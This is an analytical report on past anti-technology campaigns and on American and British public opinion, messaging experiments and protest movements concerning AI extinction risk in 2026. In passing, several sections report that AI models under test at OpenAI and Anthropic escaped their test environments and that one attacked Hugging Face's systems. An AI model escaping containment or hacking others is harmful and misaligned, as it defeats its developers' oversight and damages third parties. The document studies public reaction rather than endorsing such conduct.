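American nuclear power is not included because no rule ended it. Many of the entries are judgements. For example, Australia's children could use messaging apps, but these only partly replace the platforms they lost.

Almost all the campaigns compared here had a clear demand and a harm that people could picture, so neither condition separates those that changed policy from those that did not. The nuclear freeze campaign had about the clearest demand of all and did not change policy. Focusing events don't separate the two groups either, since half the campaigns in each group had one.

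Having allies in office most clearly separates the campaigns that changed policy from those that did not. All ten successful campaigns had such allies, compared with only one unsuccessful campaign. This is partly true by definition, since someone in office has to approve a rule. Still, French opponents of nuclear power lacked only allies in office and a divided industry. They met every other condition in the table, including a state that could have ended the programme with one decision, and they got almost nothing.

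Substitutes are more informative, because a substitute can exist whether or not a campaign wins. Seven successful campaigns had a clear substitute, compared with one that failed. Substitutes also help explain the results of the six campaigns that needed several countries to act together. The two that succeeded were against open-air nuclear tests and CFCs, and governments could still get most of what they wanted from underground testing and replacement gases. The other four failed, and none had a clear alternative to offer. The major powers also had their own reasons to sign both successful treaties.

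A divided industry and a single point of decision were each present in five of the ten campaigns that changed policy and in one that did not. Either condition may substitute for the other, since seven of the ten successful campaigns had at least one. Australia, Germany and the test ban had neither.

Half the successful campaigns took less than ten years, and the three quickest all began with warnings from scientists in the United States. These durations depend on which start and end dates are used, however. The campaign against the supersonic airliner took eleven years counting from 1960, when the Swedish engineer Bo Lundberg was already opposing such planes, but four counting from the start of Shurcliff's league. Denmark's campaign against nuclear power could be said to have succeeded in 1976, when the government shelved its reactor plans, or in 1985, when parliament ruled reactors out.

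### Two other attempts to compare

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate), nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It concludes that social norms can strongly restrain a technology, especially when regulators enforce them, and that scientists have most influence early in a technology's development. Stopping people from using a technology also slows its improvement. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as countries built more of them, until opposition and regulation reduced construction. Critics of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, and their objections stop the experiments that might show it.

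The campaigns that changed policy on the airliner, gene splicing and Danish nuclear power started early. But an early start doesn't guarantee policy change, because campaigners against autonomous weapons and nanotechnology also started early without the same success.

AI Impacts' biggest doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted to pursue these technologies. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but no company could have collected most of that. The same doubt applies to the supersonic airliner, because experts did not expect the plane Congress gave up to make money. Social media in Australia is a better test of whether a campaign can beat a profitable industry, and the industry has kept most of its young users there.

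Harrison took a different approach in *Efficacy of AI Activism* and guessed how much protest had changed the odds of each outcome.

| Outcome | Percentage points added by protest |
| --- | --- |
| A Harvard geoengineering test does not go ahead | 30 to 60 |
| Europe halts new GM crop approvals | 30 to 50 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power after 2011 | 10 to 30 |
| The United States and others ban some CFCs in the 1970s | 5 to 25 |
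| Nuclear arms treaties follow the freeze campaign | 5 to 15 |

The highest figure is for a university project whose advisory committee could put it on hold. The committee paused it in 2021, weeks after objections from Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe. The lowest figure is for treaties that needed Moscow's agreement. That ordering fits the table, but the numbers are rough. Harrison spent only two to five hours on each case. He also revised his method after a reader pointed out that he had treated each outcome as certain once people protested. If an outcome had a 50% chance without protests and a 70% chance with them, the protests added 20 percentage points, but he would originally have credited them with 50.

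### The campaigns nobody remembers

Ten successes out of sixteen can't be read as a success rate, because researchers mostly study campaigns that people have heard of, and successful campaigns are more likely to become known. Some collections leave out failures on purpose. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes only cases where somebody held back from a technology. That can show whether restraint ever happens, but not what separates those cases from ones where nobody held back.

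This kind of selection can even reverse a result. In a hypothetical set of 100 campaigns, half are about a vivid harm and half about a dull one. Twenty of the vivid campaigns win and five of the dull ones do, so a vivid harm makes winning four times as likely. If people remember every winner and every vivid loser but forget the 45 dull losers, then 80% of the remembered winners had a vivid harm, and so did 100% of the remembered losers. A researcher who studied only the remembered campaigns would conclude that vividness hurts. The even split in the table on picturable harm may have the same cause, since even nanotechnology, the dullest failure here, had a celebrity author and a novel. The split is therefore poor evidence that campaigners can do without a picturable harm.

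Some successful campaigns are forgotten too. A commenter on Harrison's study pointed out that once a campaign stops a technology, people tend to decide that it was never going to work. Quick victories also leave less of a record than long defeats. Harrison cites research that identified 61 automated decision systems that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020, including some for detecting benefit fraud. Few people could name one, though protest was key in many of the cancellations.

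The other limit is the small number of cases. Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, but the sixteen campaigns cover only nine technologies. Several campaigns also share a history, such as the two on CFCs, so they are not independent tests. In its proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab planned to study the nuclear, GM and biotechnology movements with qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with success. That method suits the problem better than counting conditions one at a time, but the same shortage of cases would limit it.

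## Does telling people what technologists think about AI change their views or lead them to act?

The evidence on AI is better than the evidence on earlier campaigns, where historians mostly have to guess what the public would have thought without the campaigns. Researchers have tested AI warnings on randomly assigned groups, and pollsters had been asking Americans about AI for years before the warnings of September 2026.

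### What technologists have told the public

The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It contained no specific demands. A second statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, signed both statements, but the heads of the leading AI companies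 did not sign the second.

Surveys give a better idea of what AI researchers in general think. In 2022, AI Impacts found that the typical machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the figure was 10% when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI. Of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey, 1,321 answered the general question about extinction. Their median answer was again 5%, but their average was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures.

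Extinction is less prominent when researchers describe their worries in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* suggests that they mostly are not. In its survey, 9.9% raised misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% the effect on jobs. Both kinds of survey can be accurate, since a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about harms that seem certain. People who have worked in technology are about as worried about extinction as Americans overall. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, which predates the September warnings, found that 43% of them were concerned that some technology would end the human race, against 41% of all Americans.

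The loudest warnings come from staff at the companies building the most capable AI systems. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade.

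Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. This time, as Nolan points out, people still working at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence under control, though he called the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

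Company heads then backed the idea too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a blog post in favour of a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also supported controlling the pace, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety questions, according to Kommersant's *Politico* (2026).

All of these people were warning about something they did not want, but a few technologists have said they would accept or even welcome AI replacing humanity. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has argued that AI will inevitably succeed humans and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Musk says that Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds.

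Such remarks might recruit more people than estimates of risk do, because people get angry more easily with someone who wants them replaced than with someone who fears an accident. This is a guess, since pollsters have mostly asked about danger and there is very little evidence of how the public reacts to the idea of succession.

### How many people fear extinction?

Poll answers about AI risk depend heavily on the question. YouGov (2023) asked Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). Between the two polls, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported on a poll question about threats to civilisation.

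Four polls from 2026 worded the question in four more ways. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the share of voters who thought extinction likely. Politico's pollster let respondents choose among several levels of risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern for human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the share who rated the risk high in a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

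| Date | What people told pollsters | Share of Americans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| November 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely (voters only) | 27% |
| Mid-September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
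| September 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |

More people say they are "concerned" about extinction than call it "likely", because someone can be concerned about an outcome they think is very unlikely. The "concerned" answers are also a poor measure of how much people worry about the subject. In the same month as the first YouGov poll, Rethink Priorities (2023) found that 72% of American adults worried about AI little or not at all.

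The October question, which produced a figure of 33%, is closer to the June question, which produced 27%. Comparing the two suggests a much smaller change in public fear, if there was any, than comparing June with September's 73%. A campaigner who used the September figure could claim that the warnings had nearly tripled public fear. Only a repeated question can show whether a warning changed anything. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions and found a shortage of good tracking studies, which put the same question to comparable samples year after year.

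### Did September change opinion?

The 2023 statement had no visible effect on answers to the one poll question asked both before and after it. Concern that AI would end the human race was slightly lower six months after the statement than about two months before. The earlier poll, in April, may be an imperfect baseline because an open letter calling for a pause had made headlines only days before.

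In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society was 39%, up from 36% in August and the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but a three-point change in a poll of 1,277 people could easily be chance.

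In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The share was 55% in March 2026 (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*) and 53% in September. Opinion of AI worsened in the year before the warnings, while companies were spending heavily on data centres and talking about lost jobs. It then changed little through the most alarming month of news about AI so far.

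The warnings may still have affected beliefs, because people can become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about whether a chatbot makes their own day better or worse. In the October poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 49% said it was bad for them personally. The best evidence that fear of extinction has risen is YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern went from 42% to 61% among liberals and from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

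Those two readings were taken three years apart, so they can't show how much of the increase among liberals was due to the events of September. Over the summer, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken out of their test environments, and one had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. President Trump, who favours fast development, called the warnings a "hoax". Any change in opinion that autumn combines the effects of the warnings, the hacks and the politicians' responses.

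The gap between the parties is probably partly due to Trump. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But in Politico's poll, taken in the week after Coxon resigned, the same share of Democrats and Republicans, 17%, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, a far more pessimistic view than Hubinger's.

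Extinction was also not what worried Americans most, even after weeks of headlines about it. The October poll asked about several risks:

| Risk from the growth of AI | Share calling it a high risk |
| --- | --- |
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide things without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

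Quinnipiac also found that respondents worried more about familiar dangers, with 52% more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

Americans want AI development to slow down, but their support for stopping it is harder to measure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in late September, including 54% of Republicans. Politico's poll found 48% for a pause and 31% against, but its respondents apparently had no middle option. When Quinnipiac offered one, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A group campaigning for a pause would be unwise to assume that everyone worried about AI supports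 one.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

Most people saw the September warnings as headlines. In March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard a much longer warning from Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. Soares made his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

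Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same anonymous survey before and after, and 89 people completed both. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third raised their estimate, 7% lowered it, and the rest stayed in the same band. The bands were up to 20 points wide, so changes within a band would not show.

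People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average estimate rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. The 27-country climate trial found a similar difference, so the Harvard pattern is believable despite the small groups.

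The size of the effect is less reliable. There was no comparison group, and people answered the second survey minutes after listening to a speaker whose views they knew. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if some of them left early because the argument annoyed them, the results would overstate its success. The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk about human extinction. Before it began, 93% of them agreed with the 2023 statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

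The event showed that the argument can persuade interested people who haven't heard it before, even when someone presents the other side, but campaigners can't easily offer the whole public an hour with Soares. The survey also didn't ask whether respondents intended to act.

### Is there a consensus to communicate?

Campaigners who quote technologists are relying on something close to what psychologists call the gateway belief model, in which learning that experts agree changes people's own beliefs, and those beliefs change which policies they support. In the climate trial, the effect shrank along the way. People's views of what scientists believed clearly changed, but their support for public action did not change directly.

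AI campaigners also have nothing like the 97% agreement that climate campaigners can quote. They could accurately report that half the researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or less, but some readers would find that appalling and others would conclude that the experts expect things to turn out fine. Researchers do agree that the risk is above zero, but that is a weaker claim than that climate change is happening. It may be better to say plainly that experts disagree and that several who know the systems well put the risk above 10%.

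Messaging about AI can also work in the industry's favour. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for beneficial uses of AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. Messages can evidently change public opinion on AI, but companies can use them too, and they have much more money than campaigners.

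Some objections to the warnings are not about expertise. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons people gave for rejecting the 2023 statement. Some did not believe that AI could cause extinction, and others thought different problems mattered more. More signatures from famous people might sway the first group but would give the second no reason to change their priorities. By Jain's figures, most people who fear extinction also rank other issues higher, since only 6% of voters put AI among their top two.

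### Which messages make people want to act

Two studies have compared extinction with other harms as a way of getting people to act, and it came last in both.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning extinction. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times and saw a typical message three or four times. Jobs ranked as the most compelling theme, followed by children. Extinction ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

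This method gives a reliable ranking, because people can't call everything important. But it measures only relative appeal, so a message could come last of the 18 and still persuade plenty of people. It also measures what people find compelling, which is a poor guide to what they do. Extinction Rebellion's focus groups preferred the polite advert, but Facebook users clicked on the blunt one. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar problem with jobs, their own winning theme. People in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the worry to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

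Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why messages about extinction do badly. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they can't relate an AI takeover to anything in their own lives. The first reason fits their results poorly, since messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death and did better than those about inequality or mental health. The third seems the strongest. Online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose amid heavy news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

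Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that films can mobilise the public, citing Schofield and Pavelchak's study of *The Day After*. That study is weak support, because its respondents became less confident that taking action would help.

Social Change Lab ran the second study. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a plan to test messages on about 1,600 people, but the randomized trial the group reported in March 2026 was larger. In that trial, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and then said how willing they were to act. The group had registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

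| Harm from AI | Score for willingness to act |
| --- | --- |
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top harm scored exactly 100, so the index appears to score the other harms relative to it. Extinction's 14 would then mean that it moved people far less than environmental damage did. It would not mean that 14% of people were willing to act, or that reading about extinction discouraged anyone.

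By the end of the study, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signatures are better evidence than stated willingness, but signing took a few seconds and came right after reading about what AI might do. It also isn't clear from the total which harm led people to sign.

Jobs came first in the American study but well behind the environment in the British one. Job losses may be more frightening in a country with weaker protection for workers, or people may find a message about jobs compelling without wanting to act on it, as the American focus groups suggest. Extinction did worst in both studies, and because they used different methods in different countries, this is fairly good evidence that it was the weakest of these themes for a general audience.

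Both studies, however, took place before September 2026, while an AI that escapes and attacks someone was still hypothetical for most people. In July and August, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction while they listen. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a story that worked with conservative and liberal men and women. The story opened with problems people already recognised, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described the OpenAI model that had escaped and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophe. This suggests that extinction may be more persuasive at the end of a story than at the start. These were still focus groups, and they measured reactions to a message rather than what people did next.

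Neither of the two larger studies focused on who delivers a warning. The closest test is in the American results, where messages about jobs and children worked better when they stated a risk than when they appealed to consensus. This is mildly discouraging for a campaign built around technologists' views.

People also seem able to become pessimistic about AI without hearing from technologists. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and work, and recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org. Respondents knew little about AI and automation, yet were widely pessimistic about jobs and wanted government to do something. On jobs, at least, lack of knowledge is not what keeps people from acting.

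Some people have acted on their worries privately. In June 2026, 42% of British adults said they deliberately limited their use of AI, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). Their main reasons were privacy and security. Avoiding a chatbot requires no organisation and puts no pressure on a government, so a campaign that raised this figure could look successful without making a law more likely.

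### What campaigners say in reply

Campaigners who emphasise extinction risk can fairly object that the two studies measure people's willingness to act on whatever they have just read about. Signing a petition about a data centre's water use doesn't show that someone would help stop the training of more capable AI systems. A campaign for a pause that uses the most popular message may therefore recruit people who want to act on a different issue.

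Some campaigners hoped to solve this by recruiting people over more immediate harms first. People would join because of jobs or deepfakes and come to worry about extinction later, just as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case too. At least one campaigner who favoured this approach turned against it after about a year of thought. The campaign against nuclear tests also gives reason to doubt it, because many supporters left once the tests moved underground. Opponents of data centres might also leave if the companies paid for their own power and water.

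Campaigners on the other side answer that many safeguards serve both purposes. A law that made companies test their systems, report incidents and admit outside auditors would help protect teenagers from chatbots and make dangerous models easier to catch. Public concern for children might then sustain an agency that could later deal with larger risks. Downs's point about institutions outlasting the alarm that created them supports this, but an agency designed to protect children from chatbots may have neither the staff nor the legal powers to control the training of frontier models.

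Another complaint about extinction warnings is that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about catastrophe and remained just as concerned about immediate harms. So campaigners who talk about extinction probably don't distract their readers from bias or jobs. The experiment can't show whether the two causes compete for the limited time of journalists and lawmakers.

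The rankings also matter less to a campaign that doesn't need broad public support. ControlAI led with extinction risk and won the backing of 112 British lawmakers by talking to them directly. A message that fails with the average adult may do well with a legislator who has half an hour to ask questions, much as Soares did well with people who had come to listen.

### Do people believe the people who built it?

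Distrust of AI companies' leaders doesn't seem to have made the public dismiss their warnings. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders, and 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, a fear some of the leaders have expressed. At least 47% must therefore hold both views (73 + 74 − 100).

It is reasonable to suspect that the warnings are advertising, because calling a product dangerous enough to end the world also implies that it is extremely powerful, and in September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon expected this accusation and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". He had just quit his job, which makes him easier to believe. Hubinger had not quit, but admitting that his employer had no plan for controlling superintelligence seems unlikely to attract investors.

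Calls for a slowdown from chief executives deserve more scepticism. They asked for coordination, which would also bind their rivals, while their own companies kept building. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August and then resumed. According to Nolan, it said that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Someone who noticed this could conclude that the warnings were insincere, or that the companies meant them but were unable to stop. Coxon holds the second view of Anthropic. He described its staff as understanding the stakes but "locked in a race to get there first".

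This distrust might help campaigners, because people who don't trust an industry tend to want someone else to supervise it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But some people who are angry about what AI is already doing refuse to join a movement about extinction because they think it adds to the companies' hype.

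An experiment could settle how much the speaker matters by giving several groups the same warning, attributed to a chief executive, a researcher who had resigned, or a scientist with no stake in the industry. The published trials mostly vary the harm described rather than the speaker. Until someone runs this experiment, the safest assumption is that Coxon and Hubinger are more convincing than their bosses, because they gave up more by speaking out.

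Neither political party is an obvious alternative for the public. In October, 49% of Americans said they trusted neither party to handle AI. Labow reports a lower figure of 39% from late September, still well above the 23% who preferred the Democrats and the 21% who preferred the Republicans.

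## Who has organised against AI development, and how many have joined?

Americans who want AI slowed down and trust neither party to do it can now choose from a growing number of campaign groups. The groups' demands differ enough that a change that satisfied one group could meet none of another's.

PauseAI, founded in 2023, has the most specific demand, which Joseph Miller, the director of its British branch, describes in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026). An international agency would decide when companies could safely build more powerful systems. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system, so that countries without leading AI companies could bargain for a share of the benefits. PauseAI holds legal marches, trains volunteers and has them lobby their own representatives. Miller models the lobbying on the American sugar industry, whose supporters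 once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks. He wants 20 volunteers in every British constituency who would all go to see their MP. His branch cost about £100,000 a year and, when he wrote, had no money secured beyond June 2026.

ControlAI needs far fewer supporters because it takes its case straight to legislators.

Pull the Plug, also British, is newer and more disruptive. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* says that Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, set it up with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. The group wants citizens' assemblies, made up of a cross-section of ordinary residents, to make binding decisions for the government on how AI should be developed. *Pull the plug*, a Guardian report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, followed four members, including a bartender who had never taken direct action before, as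 they disrupted a London hotel dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. The group has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. Another member climbed on a chair at an AI conference and gave a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram.

Irreplaceable has the broadest coalition. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched it in August 2026 to press for federal legislation, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Of the 18 partners Irreplaceable lists for its October walkout, only three seem to exist because of AI: Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race. The others include a nurses' union, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March and the consumer group Public Citizen. Stop the AI Race is closer to PauseAI in outlook, and one of its organisers spoke at the San Francisco rally.

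### Counting the marchers

The table lists the main protests with a reported turnout or number of sites.

| Date | Where, and who organised it | Turnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | London, PauseAI | About 20 |
| June 2025 | London, PauseAI | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | London, PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the day |
| 18 July 2026 | 142 places in the US, Humans First | No total, mostly a few dozen each |
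| 20 October 2026 | About 50 US cities and campuses, Irreplaceable | No total, dozens at the sites with a count |
| 21 November 2026 | London, PauseAI | Hundreds, or about 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | London, Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

The 2024 figure comes from ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). Pull the Plug's own figure of 500 for February includes people who came only to the discussion after the march. PauseAI (2026) said more than 300 people marched.

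Yeni Şafak reported that "hundreds" joined the November march. Two weeks later, ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) put the number at roughly 1,000. Neither outlet explained who had counted. A crowd of 900 would fit both descriptions, so the safest estimate is several hundred to 1,000.

WTXL, a Florida television station, reported that organisers expected protests at more than 50 sites on 20 October. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, the AI industry's home city. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of participants at one college. Other sites may have drawn more, but a crowd of several hundred would probably have made national news.

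More than 30 organisations supported the December march, including Amnesty International UK and Extinction Rebellion, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). If between 300 and 900 people came, that is an average of only 10 to 30 per organisation. Endorsing a march is evidently much easier for an organisation than persuading its members to attend one on a Saturday.

Miller says that attendance at PauseAI's British protests has doubled roughly every seven months. A reader of his post objected that half of the February crowd had come with Pull the Plug, which left about 150 who wanted a pause. By the reader's count, attendance was roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, which is not clearly steady doubling. The November march fits Miller's claim better, since doubling every seven months from 300 in February would give about 700, which is within the reported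 range.

Even so, a march of 1,000 that kept doubling every seven months would take almost six years to reach a million. Miller doesn't plan to wait that long. In his most ambitious scenario, an AI disaster alarms millions of people, who can then join a march organised by the existing movement. The same reader put the chance of continued doubling at 50%, of a big enough disaster at 10%, and of the government acting on the resulting protest at 10%, or 0.5% for all three. These are one person's guesses, and a large enough disaster might fill a march even if earlier marches had stopped doubling.

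### Did the September warnings recruit anyone?

PauseAI, which by then had groups in 17 countries, was getting about 50 new volunteers a week until OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face over the summer. The rate then doubled to about 100, and it reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning. A hotel bartender told the Guardian that she had signed up after the same two events. The jump in sign-ups is probably the most direct evidence that a technologist's warning can turn listeners into participants, although the two events came close together, so their effects are hard to separate, and nobody has reported how many of the 681 were still active a month later.

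But that number is tiny compared with the roughly seven in ten Americans who said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown.

PauseAI held rallies in Paris, London and Berlin that September. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) describes the Berlin rally as among the first of its kind in Germany, and profiles Benjamin Schmidt, a 30-year-old who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. As a student, he had assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it. His expectation that others would act is a clear example of the collective action problem Mancur Olson described.

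### The fight over data centres

In February, more than 300 people came to a city council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in a room built for 80, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). They opposed one fairly small data centre, a building full of computers for running AI, less than two weeks after the plan became public. About as many people marched that month in London, a city of nine million, in what was then the largest protest ever held about AI.

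News reports often say that more than 800 groups in 49 states oppose data centres. The figure comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), which counted 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 at the end of March. A later count, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), found 843, in every state except Hawaii. The reports repeat the number correctly, but they all rely on one organisation, which sells the detailed data behind its counts. It is a little odd that the total more than doubled in three months and then rose by ten, and some of the jump may have come from a more thorough search.

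A separate count by campaigners found 268 local groups organising on Facebook and more than 360,000 people mobilised in 37 states, according to OK Energy Today's *Growing technology battles* (2026). That is about 1,300 people per group. The total probably consists mostly of Facebook members, in which case many did no more than click a button, and some probably belong to several groups. ACLED, which records protests around the world, provides better evidence that the opposition is growing. Its *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) also found that demonstrations against data centres were rising in 2026.

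These groups are a movement only in a loose sense. Spotlight PA (2026) describes a series of distinct, simultaneous fights over some 1,500 planned data centres, with concerns that differ from place to place. Jefferson Public Radio asks whether this is a popular revolt or nimbyism, the wish to have a nuisance built somewhere else. Fortune (2026) reported that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, but this doesn't settle how much of the opposition is local self-interest. ACLED cites Pew research that 42% of Americans live within five miles of an operating or planned data centre, and about 42% of opponents would too if they were spread around the country like everyone else. The 8% therefore probably reflects a narrower idea of "near", or people who don't know what is planned nearby.

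The first attempt to unite the local campaigns came from the political right. Humans First, whose co-founder Amy Kremer once helped lead the Tea Party, coordinated the protests of 18 July. The Straits Times' *US data centre protests go national as backlash grows* (2026) reports that Kremer compared the anger to the early Tea Party. The organisers gave no total attendance, and footage suggested that most gatherings drew a few dozen people, according to TVN24's *Amerykanie w ponad 140 miejscach protestowali przeciwko centrom danych*. Small rallies can still matter. The rainfall study attributed the Tea Party's success partly to the local groups that its first rallies created, and hundreds of groups already oppose data centres.

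### One supporter in two thousand

Many more people agree with the protesters than have joined them. In September's Quinnipiac poll, 77% of Americans wanted companies to slow AI development (47%) or stop it for now (30%). That is about 208 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults.

Nobody has counted the Americans who have protested, but a generous estimate is possible:

- On 18 July there were 142 protests. At 50 people each, that is 7,100.
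- On 20 October there were about 50. At 100 people each, that is 5,000.
- Each of the 833 local groups may have brought people to a council meeting or rally of its own. At 100 different people each, that is 83,300.

In total, about 95,000 people have protested, or one supporter in about 2,200. On the two national days alone, about 12,000 people protested, or one supporter in 17,000.

In Klandermans and Oegema's study of the Dutch peace movement, about three quarters of those interviewed sympathised with it and about 4% went to the 1983 demonstration, or roughly one sympathiser in 19. If Americans who sympathise with the campaign against AI had protested at the same rate, 11 million would have taken part. Even the generous estimate is less than a hundredth of that.

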